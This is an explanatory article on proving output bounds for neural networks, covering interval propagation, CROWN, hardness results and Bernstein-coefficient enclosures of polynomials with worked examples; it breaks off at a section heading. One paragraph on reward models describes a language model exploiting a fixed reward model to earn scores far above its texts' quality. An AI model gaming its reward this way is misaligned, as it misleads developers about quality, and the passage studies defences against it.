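# Bernstein coefficients as certificates for the output range of neural networks and reward models

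## What does it mean to certify a model's output over a box of inputs?

A trained neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one or more numbers. Certifying its output means proving that the output stays between two stated limits for every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. Engineers want such proofs for networks that help fly aircraft or recognise road signs, and the field that supplies them is called neural network verification. Polynomials have a much older guarantee of the same kind. Any polynomial can be written in a form due to the mathematician Sergei Bernstein, and its values over a box lie between its smallest and largest coefficients in that form. Most neural networks are not polynomials, so this guarantee does not apply to them directly.

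### Boxes, ranges and enclosures

A box is a set of inputs in which each coordinate ranges independently over an interval. The pairs (x₁, x₂) with both numbers between 0 and 1 form a box, and so do the images that differ from a given photograph by at most 1/255 in every pixel. A disc is not a box, because the range of one coordinate depends on the value of the other.

The output range of a model over a box is the exact interval between its smallest and largest outputs there. An enclosure is an interval proved to contain the output range, possibly wider than it. *DeepBern-Nets* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) defines a lower bound as any number at or below the minimum output and an upper bound as any number at or above the maximum. The interval from minus a billion to a billion is therefore a correct enclosure for many networks, but it is too wide to be useful, and the hard part is finding a narrow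 one.

A method is sound if its stated bounds always hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true statement of the kind it handles. Suppose a model's largest output over a box is 0.9, and someone needs to know that the output stays below 1. A sound but incomplete method might return an upper bound of 1.3, which is correct but too loose to prove this. An unsound method might return 0.8, a false bound that is worse than no answer. A complete method would eventually prove that the output stays below 1, but it can take a long time. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) notes that complete methods fall back on exhaustive enumeration in the worst case, while incomplete ones scale to larger models.

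Soundness is usually a claim about exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that whether an input very close to the limit counts as a violation may depend on numerical details of how the network runs.

### Networks and reward models

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a function that maps a vector x to f(Ax + b), where A is a matrix of weights, b is a vector and f is an activation function. A feed-forward network is a sequence of such layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Each entry of a layer's output belongs to one neuron, and the neuron's pre-activation is its entry of Ax + b, before f is applied. The most common activation function in this literature is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive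 numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network that uses only ReLU computes a function made of flat pieces joined along creases.

One of Bollig's examples is small enough to check by hand. Three neurons have the pre-activations x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂, and the output is

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger, so the network computes the maximum of its two inputs.

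A reward model is a network that gives a text a single score. Developers typically train one on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. They then use its scores instead of human judgements to train a language model or to pick the best of several drafts. A language model that trains for long enough against a fixed reward model may produce texts that score far higher than their quality warrants. An upper limit on the score, proved over a whole set of inputs, would cap what a language model could gain this way. A developer could compare that limit with the scores of answers known to be good, but the limit would not make the score a better measure of quality.

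### Why trying many inputs is not enough

The obvious alternative to a proof is to run the model on many inputs from the box and record the smallest and largest outputs. The true output range includes both values, but it could extend beyond them, because without further assumptions about the model, the tested outputs don't limit the output at an untested input.

Three ReLU neurons are enough to make the difference matter. Take one input x between 0 and 1, a small number δ, and the network

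(1/δ) · [ReLU(x − 0.3 + δ) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.3) + ReLU(x − 0.3 − δ)].

The model's output is zero everywhere except in a spike of width 2δ around 0.3, where it climbs to 1. With δ = 0.00001, a thousand inputs drawn at random will all miss the spike about 98% of the time, and the tester will see only zeros.

A better search finds more counterexamples but can still miss some. Gowal and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on a handwritten "eight", looking for changes of at most 0.1 per pixel that altered the classification. An attack that follows the network's gradient, run for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, found none, but exhaustive search found one that turned the "eight" into a "two". SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, can also miss counterexamples, because it samples the box evenly and then optimises from the most promising points. Its author describes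 the resulting output bounds as under-approximations, and its verdicts that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound". In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

A Lipschitz constant is a number L such that the output changes by at most L times the distance between any two inputs, so it can connect tested inputs with untested ones. Given L, one evaluation at the centre of the box certifies that the output anywhere in the box differs from the output at the centre by at most L times half the box's diagonal. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) bases its verification method on this inequality, computing L once and then cutting the box into smaller and smaller pieces. The bound is quick to compute but often very loose. For the spike above, L is 100,000, and the certificate places the output between −50,000 and 50,000. The bound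 also gets looser as the number of input coordinates grows. If a box extends ε either side of its centre in each of n coordinates, half its diagonal is ε√n, which is 28ε for an image of 784 pixels. L itself must also be proved, because a Lipschitz constant estimated from samples can be too low, just as a maximum estimated from samples can.

### Passing intervals through the layers

Interval bound propagation computes an interval for each neuron, layer by layer, so it doesn't need the Lipschitz constant. For a weighted sum, Gowal and colleagues describe the incoming intervals by their centres μ and half-widths r. The new centres are Wμ + b, where W holds the weights and b the biases, and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the ends of the new one. The method takes about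 as much computation as running the network twice. It is sound because each new interval contains every value that the old intervals allow.

Consider the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1]. It computes the absolute value of x, so its output range is [0, 1]. Interval bound propagation runs as follows:

1. The two pre-activations, x and −x, each lie in [−1, 1].
2. After ReLU, each neuron's output lies in [0, 1].
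3. The sum therefore lies in [0, 2].

The output could be 2 only if both neurons reached 1 together, which would require x = 1 and x = −1 at the same time. The procedure keeps an interval for each neuron but doesn't record that both depend on the same x. Researchers call this the dependency problem. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a simpler example, in which interval subtraction puts x − x in [−1, 1] for x in [0, 1].

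For networks trained in the ordinary way, interval bounds are often too loose to use. Gowal and colleagues got fairly tight bounds by including them in the training objective for image classifiers. They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. The share of test images without a proof of correct classification fell to 8.05%, from a previous best of 19.32%.

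Training cannot remove the problem entirely. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any ReLU network that classifies just three points on a line, there is a true statement about its robustness that interval analysis cannot prove. They also considered points spaced two units apart with alternating labels, where the goal is to prove that each label holds within half a unit of its point. With nine or more points, interval analysis cannot prove this for any network with one hidden layer (a single layer of ReLU neurons before the output), even though some of these networks classify all the neighbourhoods correctly.

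### Replacing the activation by straight lines

The remedy is to carry formulas in the input through the layers, so that x and −x can still cancel. Linear relaxation does this by enclosing each activation function between straight lines. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version, CROWN. If a neuron's pre-activation z lies in [l, u] with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) lies on or below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which is u(z − l)/(u − l). For the lower bound, *Fastened CROWN* (2019) notes that any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is as tight as a single line can be. CROWN works backward from the output to the input, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line depending on the sign of the weight that multiplies it. This gives one linear function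 of the input that bounds the network's output from above and another that bounds it from below, and a simple formula gives the extremes of a linear function over a box.

On the absolute-value network, both pre-activations lie in [−1, 1], so the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2, which add up to an upper bound of 1. If both lower lines have slope 0, the lower bound is 0 and the enclosure is the true range, [0, 1]. Other slopes can give a looser enclosure. For example, slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second gives a lower bound of x, which falls to −1 at x = −1.

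For Bollig's maximum network, an upper line does not give the exact upper bound. Over the box where x₁ and x₂ both run from 0 to 1, the output range is again [0, 1], and interval bound propagation again gives [0, 2]. Only the neuron with pre-activation x₁ − x₂ can be on either side of zero, and its upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding the exact x₂ from the other two neurons gives (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 3/2 at the corner (1, 1). No other upper line gives a bound below 3/2. Splitting the box into two cases gives the exact bound of 1, because the output is x₁ where x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ elsewhere.

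The strongest current tools combine these techniques. α,β-CROWN, which placed first in the 2026 competition, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent and then splits cases for as long as the time limit allows. Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with k undecided neurons can require up to 2ᵏ cases.

### Why exact bounds are out of reach in general

No known method avoids that exponential growth for every network, and there is good reason to think none exists. Computing the exact output range of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so a method whose running time grew only polynomially with the size of the network would show that P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that even with one hidden layer and one output, it is NP-hard to decide whether the output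 stays at or below a given threshold. This holds for any fixed threshold and any set of inputs with an interior, so a small box is no easier than a large one.

Their proof uses the absolute-value network from above as its building block. Take a graph whose edges carry positive or negative weights, and give each vertex i an input xᵢ. For each edge between i and j, add its weight times

ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ),

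which is the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ. If every input is 0 or 1, the vertices fall into two groups, and the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Froese and colleagues show that the output is positive somewhere exactly when some division of the vertices has a positive total. Finding out whether such a division exists is a known hard problem.

Earlier results covered networks with several outputs or many layers. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) reports flaws in some of the earlier proofs but finds no reason to doubt the claim. The difficulty comes from determining which of each ReLU's two pieces applies. According to *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), once those choices are fixed, the rest is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The problem can remain hard for deep networks with few inputs.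 *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves this for networks with four inputs and a width of four neurons, though it allows inputs from general convex sets, not only boxes.

Therefore, unless P = NP, every fast and sound method returns too wide an enclosure for some networks. This applies to interval bound propagation, CROWN, and any such method built from polynomials. Froese and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that even approximating the answer is hard for deep networks. These results concern the worst case, so a fast method may still do well on the networks people actually train.

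Bernstein coefficients look like a candidate for such a method. They give guaranteed bounds on a polynomial over a whole box, without a search or a Lipschitz constant. Can we also use them to bound a neural network's output?

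## Why do Bernstein coefficients bound a polynomial over a box?

The proof that Bernstein coefficients bound a polynomial over a box is short. It works because the Bernstein basis polynomials are never negative on the box and always add up to one.

### The Bernstein form on an interval

The usual way to write a polynomial is as a sum of powers, a₀ + a₁x + … + aₙxⁿ. The Bernstein form describes the same polynomial with different building blocks. For degree n on the interval [0, 1], these are the n + 1 Bernstein basis polynomials

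Bₖ(x) = C(n, k) · xᵏ · (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k = 0, 1, …, n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For degree 3 they are (1 − x)³, 3x(1 − x)², 3x²(1 − x) and x³. Every polynomial of degree at most n equals c₀B₀(x) + … + cₙBₙ(x) for exactly one list of weights, and those weights are its Bernstein coefficients.

Farouki (2013), in *The Bernstein polynomial basis*, gives the formula that turns power coefficients into Bernstein coefficients:

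cⱼ = the sum, over k from 0 to j, of [C(j, k) / C(n, k)] · aₖ.

To derive it, we multiply xᵏ by (x + (1 − x))ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which equals 1, and expand. Each term is some Bⱼ with j ≥ k, multiplied by the positive coefficient C(j, k)/C(n, k).

Take the cubic p(x) = x³ + x² − x + 1. Its power coefficients, starting from the constant, are 1, −1, 1 and 1, so

- c₀ = 1
- c₁ = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3
- c₂ = 1 − 2/3 + 1/3 = 2/3
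- c₃ = 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 2.

### Why the coefficients enclose the values

Let m be the smallest Bernstein coefficient and M the largest, and take any x in [0, 1].

1. Both x and 1 − x are at least 0, so every Bₖ(x) is at least 0.
2. By the binomial theorem, B₀(x) + … + Bₙ(x) = (x + (1 − x))ⁿ = 1.
3. The value p(x) = c₀B₀(x) + … + cₙBₙ(x) is therefore a weighted average of the coefficients.
4. An average cannot be smaller than the smallest number in it or larger than the largest, so m ≤ p(x) ≤ M.

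For the cubic, this proves from only four coefficients that p(x) lies in [2/3, 2] for every x between 0 and 1. The proof does not work outside the interval because either x or 1 − x is negative there. For instance, the cubic equals −1 at x = −2.

As Farouki points out, the weight Bₖ(x) is also the probability of getting exactly k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x. If a game pays cₖ for k heads, then p(x) is the average payout, which lies between the smallest and largest payouts for any such coin.

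At x = 1/3 the four weights are 8/27, 12/27, 6/27 and 1/27, and the weighted average of 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 2 is 22/27, or about 0.815. This is the cubic's minimum on [0, 1], since its derivative, (3x − 1)(x + 1), is zero on that interval only at x = 1/3. The output range is [22/27, 2], so the upper bound of 2 is exact and the lower bound of 2/3 is too low by 4/27.

Interval arithmetic applied term by term gives a looser bound. It places x³ and x² in [0, 1] and −x in [−1, 0], and after adding 1 it returns [0, 3]. This is the dependency problem again, because the lower limit of 0 would require x to be 1 in one term and 0 in the others. The Bernstein conversion combines all the powers of x before the minimum and maximum are taken.

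On [0, 1], the Bernstein enclosure is never wider than the one from term-by-term interval arithmetic. Each Bernstein coefficient is the constant term plus the other power coefficients, each multiplied by a ratio C(j, k)/C(n, k) between 0 and 1. The term-by-term enclosure contains every sum of this form, so it contains every Bernstein coefficient.

The bounds from interval arithmetic depend on how the polynomial is written, and a good choice of form can make them tighter than the Bernstein bounds. Interval arithmetic returns [0, 2] for the cubic in the nested form ((x + 1)x − 1)x + 1. For (2x − 1)², it gives the exact range, [0, 1], if the program uses the fact that squares are never negative. The Bernstein coefficients of that polynomial are 1, −1 and 1, which give the wider range [−1, 1]. But the Bernstein coefficients don't depend on how the formula is written, because each polynomial has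 only one list of them once the degree and the interval are fixed.

### From an interval to a box

For an interval [l, u], the substitution x = l + (u − l)t turns p into a polynomial in t on [0, 1], and the conversion formula then applies. In terms of x, the basis polynomials are

C(n, k) · (x − l)ᵏ · (u − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / (u − l)ⁿ.

The coefficients depend on the interval as well as on the polynomial. On [1, 2], the cubic becomes 2 + 4t + 4t² + t³, with Bernstein coefficients 2, 10/3, 6 and 11.

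With several inputs, each basis polynomial is a product with one factor for each coordinate. *The Bernstein Algorithm* (Garloff, 1993) gives the general conversion. Each power coefficient again receives a weight, now the product of the ratios C(j, k)/C(n, k) for all the coordinates. If the polynomial has degree n₁ in the first input, n₂ in the second and so on, it has (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)… Bernstein coefficients.

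The proof barely changes. Each product is non-negative because its factors are, and the products sum to 1 because their sum equals the product of the original sums, each of which is 1. So the value of the polynomial at any point of the box is still a weighted average of its coefficients.

Consider x + y − 2xy on the square where x and y both run from 0 to 1. If x and y are the chances of two independent events, this is the chance that exactly one of them happens. The polynomial has degree 1 in each input, so there are four basis polynomials:

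| Basis polynomial | Bernstein coefficient | Matching corner (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − x)(1 − y) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| x(1 − y) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (1 − x)y | 1 | (0, 1) |
| xy | 0 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | (1, 1) |

The enclosure is [0, 1]. This is exactly the output range, because the polynomial equals 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 0). Term-by-term interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2].

### When a bound is exact

At x = 0 every basis polynomial is zero except B₀, which is 1, so p(0) = c₀. Similarly, p(1) = cₙ. On a box, the coefficient for each corner equals the polynomial's value there. The other coefficients are generally not values of the polynomial at any point. For example, two of the cubic's coefficients are 2/3, but the cubic never equals 2/3 on [0, 1].

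If the smallest coefficient belongs to a corner, it is both a lower bound and a value the polynomial takes, so it is the minimum. The same reasoning applies to the maximum. Any polynomial of degree at most 1 in each input has only corner coefficients, so its enclosure is exact.

The converse also holds. Garloff states that a bound is exact only if the extreme coefficient appears at a corner. Suppose a polynomial equals its smallest coefficient, m, at a point inside the box. Every weight is positive there, so the weighted average of the coefficients can equal m only if every coefficient equals m, including those at the corners. For a point on a face, the same argument applies to that face's coefficients.

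We can therefore tell from the coefficients which bounds are exact, without knowing the output range. For the cubic on [0, 1], the largest coefficient, 2, is at the corner x = 1, so the upper bound is exact. The two smallest coefficients, both 2/3, are in the middle of the list, so the true minimum is larger than 2/3.

A minimum at a corner is not enough by itself. Garloff's example is the polynomial

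512x¹⁰ − 1280x⁸ + 1120x⁶ − 400x⁴ + 50x² − 1,

whose values on [0, 1] run from −1 to 1. It equals −1 at x = 0, so c₀ = −1, but c₉ is −9. The largest coefficient, c₈, is 53/3, so the enclosure is roughly [−9, 17.7] for an output range of [−1, 1]. Subdivision and degree elevation, which recompute the coefficients on smaller boxes or for a higher degree, can narrow such an enclosure.

### Finding out whether a polynomial rises or falls

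The same coefficients can also prove that a polynomial only rises, or only falls, over the box. Differentiating a basis polynomial of degree n gives n times the difference between two basis polynomials of degree n − 1. After collecting terms, the derivative of p on [0, 1] is itself in Bernstein form, with the n coefficients

n(c₁ − c₀), n(c₂ − c₁), …, n(cₙ − cₙ₋₁).

On [l, u], the Bernstein coefficients of the derivative are the differences between consecutive coefficients of p, multiplied by the degree of p and divided by u − l. They bound the derivative just as the coefficients of p bound p. So if no coefficient of p is smaller than the one before it, the derivative is never negative on [l, u] and p never decreases there. This monotonicity test requires only subtraction.

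On [1, 2], the cubic's coefficients are 2, 10/3, 6 and 11. They increase, so the cubic increases too, and its range is exactly [2, 11]. On [0, 1], its coefficients are 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 2, and its derivative's coefficients are −1, 0 and 4. The derivative's coefficients have mixed signs, so the test is inconclusive. The cubic is in fact not monotone on this interval, since it falls until x = 1/3 and then rises.

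The test can also miss an increasing polynomial. The cubic (2x − 1)³ increases from −1 to 1 on [0, 1], but its coefficients are −1, 1, −1 and 1. Its enclosure is still exact because the first and last coefficients are the smallest and largest.

With several inputs, the monotonicity test compares neighbouring coefficients along one coordinate at a time. If they never decrease along the first coordinate, the minimum over the box lies on the face where that coordinate is smallest, and the maximum lies on the opposite face. A program that needs a better bound can then search these faces, which have one coordinate fewer, instead of the whole box. The test does not tighten the current bounds, because the smallest coefficient is already on the first face and the largest on the second. *An efficient algorithm for range computation of polynomials using the Bernstein form* lists the test among four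 ways to speed up such a search, along with a simplified version of the corner check.

### Where the enclosure came from

Bernstein introduced his polynomials in 1912 to give a short proof that some polynomial comes as close as desired to any continuous function on an interval. His construction uses the function's values at 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 as coefficients, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bernstein-Bézier form* calls the result the Bernstein polynomial of the function. This polynomial usually differs from the function, even when the function is itself a polynomial. For x² and n = 2, the sampled values 0, 1/4 and 1 are the Bernstein coefficients of (x² + x)/2, while those of x² are 0, 0 and 1. To bound a polynomial, the enclosure theorem needs the coefficients obtained by converting that polynomial to Bernstein form, because the sampled values bound only the new polynomial.

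These approximations improve slowly as n grows, and for about fifty years hardly anyone used them in computation. Farouki quotes a 1963 textbook in which Philip Davis attributes this disuse to the slow convergence. Around then, Paul de Casteljau at Citroën and Pierre Bézier at Renault were developing the same mathematics to describe car bodies. Designers shape a Bézier curve by moving a few control points, which are its Bernstein coefficients in two or three dimensions. The curve always stays inside the smallest convex region containing those points, and the range enclosure is the one-dimensional case of this property.

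In their *Preface* to a centenary issue of *Reliable Computing*, Garloff and Smith trace the use of the coefficients as bounds on a polynomial to a 1966 paper by G. T. Cargo and Oved Shisha, "The Bernstein form of a polynomial". In 1970 Theodore Rivlin proved that the bounds converge to the true range as the degree rises. Rokne (1976) credited the algorithm to Rivlin, with a "see also" for Cargo and Shisha, and extended it from [0, 1] to any finite interval and to power coefficients known only to lie within intervals. Lane and Riesenfeld added subdivision in 1981, and Garloff extended the method to boxes in 1986.

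Garloff's 1993 paper applied Bernstein coefficients to control engineering. Engineers call a system stable if disturbances die out, and they often know its parameters only to within some tolerance. A theorem shows that if one setting in the box of possible parameters is stable, the whole box is stable exactly when a certain polynomial is positive everywhere on it. The polynomial is positive there if its smallest Bernstein coefficient is positive. In one of Garloff's examples, the polynomial had 8 variables and 65 terms. The program tested 12 boxes of different sizes to find how much the parameters could vary without losing stability. It never had to subdivide a box, and the run took 47 seconds on a workstation of the time.

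### What a checker has to recompute

Suppose someone claims that a polynomial is at least 2/3 everywhere on a box and supplies its Bernstein coefficients as the certificate. A checker who does not trust the claimant needs to

1. confirm that the polynomial and the box are the ones in question,
2. recompute the coefficients from the power form, or expand the supplied ones and confirm that they give back the same polynomial,
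3. compare every coefficient with 2/3.

The checker does not need to search the box, evaluate the polynomial at any input, or know how the claimant found the coefficients. Step 1 is trivial for the examples so far, but it becomes the main difficulty when the polynomial only approximates a neural network.

Rounding errors can make step 2 unreliable. A checker can avoid them by working with exact fractions, since the conversion formula only adds, multiplies and divides, and every floating-point number is itself a fraction. Garloff and Smith recommend interval arithmetic, which encloses each exact result in an interval. The checker then compares the lower end of each coefficient's interval with the claimed lower bound.

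Farouki shows how serious rounding errors can be with a polynomial that James Wilkinson made famous, which has degree 20 and roots at 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on up to 1. Changing its power coefficients by about five parts in ten billion makes ten of the twenty roots complex. A change of the same relative size in the Bernstein coefficients moves no root by more than 0.00000001. Farouki also proves that, for any polynomial and any point in [0, 1], the largest change in value that relative errors of a given size in the coefficients can cause is no greater in Bernstein form than in power form. The advantage is greatest for a program that keeps the polynomial in Bernstein form throughout, because converting power coefficients that already contain errors does not remove the errors.

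### Proofs checked by machine

A checker's program might also have mistakes, so several groups have proved the enclosure theorem in a proof assistant, a program that verifies each logical step of a proof. Bertot, Guilhot and Mahboubi (2011) used the proof assistant Coq in *A formal study of Bernstein coefficients and polynomials*, and kept their proofs as independent as possible of how a computer represents rational and real numbers. Garloff and Smith also mention Flyspeck, a project to formally prove the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of equal spheres, which used Bernstein polynomials to prove inequalities.

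César Muñoz and Anthony Narkawicz built a library for PVS, a proof assistant used at NASA, and described it in *Formalization of Bernstein Polynomials and Applications to Global Optimization* (2012). The library includes a command that proves polynomial inequalities automatically. One of NASA's examples is the polynomial

4x² − 2.1x⁴ + x⁶/3 + (x − 3)y − 4y² + 4y⁴

on the box where x runs from −0.5 to 1 and y from −2 to 1. The command proves that the polynomial is greater than −3.4 everywhere on the box and less than −3.39 somewhere, so its minimum lies between these two numbers.

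The smallest Bernstein coefficient over that whole box is about −32.9, so applying the enclosure once gives a bound much too loose to prove the first statement. Proving it requires dividing the box into smaller ones. A corner coefficient below −3.39 on any smaller box would prove the second statement, because a corner coefficient equals the polynomial's value at that corner.

NASA's interest in Bernstein polynomials comes from aviation. In *Formal Verification of Conflict Detection Algorithms for Arbitrary Trajectories*, Narkawicz and Muñoz use them to design programs that detect whether two aircraft will come too close. Their method handles curved flight paths, and they designed it so that a proof assistant can verify the resulting programs.

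Fatnassi and Shoukry's (2022) solver, *PolyARBerNN*, uses the enclosure to discard regions where a polynomial cannot change sign, then passes the small remaining regions to slower, complete methods. A neural network helps choose which approximation to try next, but it cannot make the result unsound, because the solver discards a region only after proving a bound there. They report a hundredfold speedup over the PVS library and two general-purpose solvers.

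Fatnassi and Shoukry say that the PVS library is impractical for polynomials with many variables and is not complete for non-strict inequalities (those that allow equality). The corner rule explains the second limit. Suppose a program tries to prove that (x − 1/3)² ≥ 0 on [0, 1] by repeatedly cutting the interval in half. No cut falls exactly on 1/3, so at every stage some interval [l, u] has 1/3 strictly inside it. The middle coefficient on that interval is (l − 1/3)(u − 1/3), which is negative. The lower bound approaches 0 but never reaches it, so the program never proves the inequality, even though it is true.

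## How close are the bounds, and what does it cost to tighten them?

For the cubic x³ + x² − x + 1 on [0, 1], the Bernstein coefficients 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 2 give a lower bound of 2/3, but the true minimum is about 0.815. There are two standard ways to improve this bound. Degree elevation rewrites the polynomial in a Bernstein basis of higher degree. Subdivision cuts the input box into smaller boxes and recomputes the coefficients on each. Subdivision tightens the bound much faster, but with many inputs there can be too many coefficients to compute even before subdividing.

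### Raising the degree

A cubic is also a polynomial of degree 4 whose x⁴ coefficient happens to be zero, so it has a Bernstein form of degree 4 as well. To go from degree n to degree n + 1, we keep the first and last coefficients and fill in the rest with weighted averages of neighbours:

new cₖ = [k/(n + 1)] · cₖ₋₁ + [1 − k/(n + 1)] · cₖ, for k = 1, …, n.

An average of old coefficients cannot lie outside their range, so the enclosure never gets wider, though it may not get narrower either. The cubic's coefficients for degree 4 are 1, 3/4, 2/3, 1 and 2, so the lower bound is still 2/3. It rises to 7/10 at degree 5.

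Hamadneh, Al-Zoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Optimization of Polynomials and Rational Functions over Boxes*, give an explicit limit on the error over the unit box. If the Bernstein form has degree K in every input, each Bernstein coefficient is within T/K of the polynomial's value at a matching grid point. T is a sum over the polynomial's terms, where each term contributes the absolute value of its coefficient times the sum of (e − 1)² over its exponents e of 2 or more. The value at a grid point is never below the polynomial's minimum, so the smallest Bernstein coefficient is at most T/K below that minimum.

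For the cubic, T is 1 + 4 = 5. At degree 3 the theorem limits the gap to 5/3, but the actual gap is 4/27, so the theorem can greatly overestimate the gap. For Garloff's degree-10 example, whose values run from −1 to 1, T is 135,842. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 from this theorem alone would require a degree above 1.3 million.

### Cutting the interval

Subdivision does not require a fresh conversion from powers of x. De Casteljau's algorithm, named after the Citroën engineer, computes the coefficients on both halves of an interval from the coefficients on the whole. For the cubic it runs as follows:

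1. Start with 1, 2/3, 2/3, 2.
2. Average each pair of neighbours, which gives 5/6, 2/3, 4/3.
3. Average neighbours again, which gives 3/4, 1.
4. Average once more, which gives 7/8.

The first numbers in the rows are the coefficients on [0, 1/2], namely 1, 5/6, 3/4 and 7/8. The last numbers, read from the bottom row up, are the coefficients on [1/2, 1], namely 7/8, 1, 4/3 and 2. Both lists contain 7/8 because it is the cubic's value at 1/2. To split the interval at a fraction λ of its length instead of at the midpoint, we replace each average with (1 − λ) times the left neighbour plus λ times the right one.

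Six averages have raised the lower bound from 2/3 to 3/4. The coefficients increase on the right half, so the cubic does too, and its minimum there is exactly 7/8. Only the left half therefore needs another cut. Each later stage also leaves only one piece to cut.

| Halvings | Lower bound (rounded down) | Gap to the true minimum | Degree at which elevation does as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6666 | 0.148 | 3 |
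| 1 | 0.7500 | 0.065 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.8020 | 0.0127 | 36 |
| 3 | 0.8111 | 0.0036 | 124 |
| 4 | 0.8139 | 0.00085 | 525 |

After the first few steps, each halving divides the gap by about four. Degree elevation requires about four times the degree for the same reduction.

Subdivision tightens the bounds because a short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight, and the Bernstein coefficients are exact for a straight line. On an interval of width w, substituting x = l + wt gives the coefficient of tᵏ a factor of wᵏ. Constant and linear terms contribute nothing to T, so the remaining terms shrink at least as fast as w². Hamadneh and colleagues state the general result that the error on a box is at most a constant times the square of its longest side, and at most a constant times 4⁻ᵈ after d rounds of halving every side. Titi and Garloff (2018), in *Matrix Methods for the Tensorial Bernstein Form*,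 recommend subdivision over degree elevation for this reason.

### Searching only where it matters

A program that halves every piece at every stage does a lot of unnecessary work. Branch and bound avoids most of it. To find a minimum, the program keeps a list of boxes and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the Bernstein coefficients on each new box. The smallest coefficient on the list is a lower bound for the minimum.
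2. Record the smallest corner coefficient found so far, which is an upper bound for the minimum.
3. Discard every box whose smallest coefficient is no lower than the recorded value.
4. Cut the box with the smallest coefficient in two, and stop once the two bounds are close enough.

Four cuts prove that the cubic's minimum lies between 0.8139 and 0.8157. *Safe, Optimal, Real-time Trajectory Planning with a Parallel Constrained Bernstein Algorithm* (2020) uses a search of this kind, run in parallel, to plan trajectories.

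Often the task is only to prove that a polynomial is never negative. The program can then set aside a piece of the domain as soon as all the Bernstein coefficients on it are non-negative. *Improved Nonnegativity Testing in the Bernstein Basis via Geometric Means* (2023) notes that on an interval this procedure always ends if the polynomial is positive. It ends because the error eventually drops below the polynomial's minimum, which is above zero.

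If a polynomial's minimum is zero, whether subdivision can prove it non-negative may depend on where the cuts fall. Repeated halving never proves that (x − 1/3)² is non-negative, because no cut lands on 1/3. One cut is enough for (1 − 2x)², whose coefficients 1, −1, 1 become 1, 0, 0 on the left half and 0, 0, 1 on the right. *Subdivision Points in the Bernstein Approach* (Ray, 2010) tested a new rule for choosing the cutting point, together with three existing rules for choosing which coordinate to cut. The new rule needed less time and fewer cuts overall.

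Subdivision also changes what a checker has to verify. *IneqAgent* (2026) describes a system for proving inequalities in the proof assistant Lean. One of its methods produces a tree of cuts with a non-negative Bernstein expansion for every final box. Lean then checks each expansion against the original polynomial and checks that the final boxes together cover the whole original box, because the inequality would be unproven for inputs in any missing box.

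### The number of coefficients

A polynomial of degree d in each of n inputs has (d + 1)ⁿ Bernstein coefficients. The last row of this table is for 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit.

| Inputs | Degree 1 in each | Degree 2 in each | Degree 3 in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 4,096 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 129,140,163 | about 17 billion |
| 784 | about 10²³⁶ | about 10³⁷⁴ | about 10⁴⁷² |

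The coefficients for 17 inputs of degree 2 take about a gigabyte of memory. *On the Complexity of the Bernstein Combinatorial Problem* (Michelucci, Foufou and Kubicki, 2012) puts the practical limit for computing them all at six or seven inputs of low degree.

Tightening the bounds requires many more boxes or coefficients. With n inputs, halving every side of a box produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes, so a program with 17 inputs that discarded nothing would need 131,072 boxes to divide the error by four once. Branch and bound helps only to the extent that it can discard boxes early. Degree elevation has the same problem, since a form of degree K in each input has (K + 1)ⁿ coefficients.

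Better algorithms reduce the work per coefficient. Six inputs of degree 7 give 262,144 coefficients, and applying the conversion formula to each separately means adding up about 2.2 billion products. The method that Titi and Garloff describe handles one input at a time and shares the intermediate sums, so it takes about 7.1 million operations on the unit box, or 27 per coefficient. For cutting a box, they found matrix formulas that take fewer operations than de Casteljau's algorithm when the degree is above 4, while de Casteljau's algorithm is better up to degree 3. With all of these methods, the number of coefficients still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, n.

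### Why a cleverer algorithm will not remove the problem

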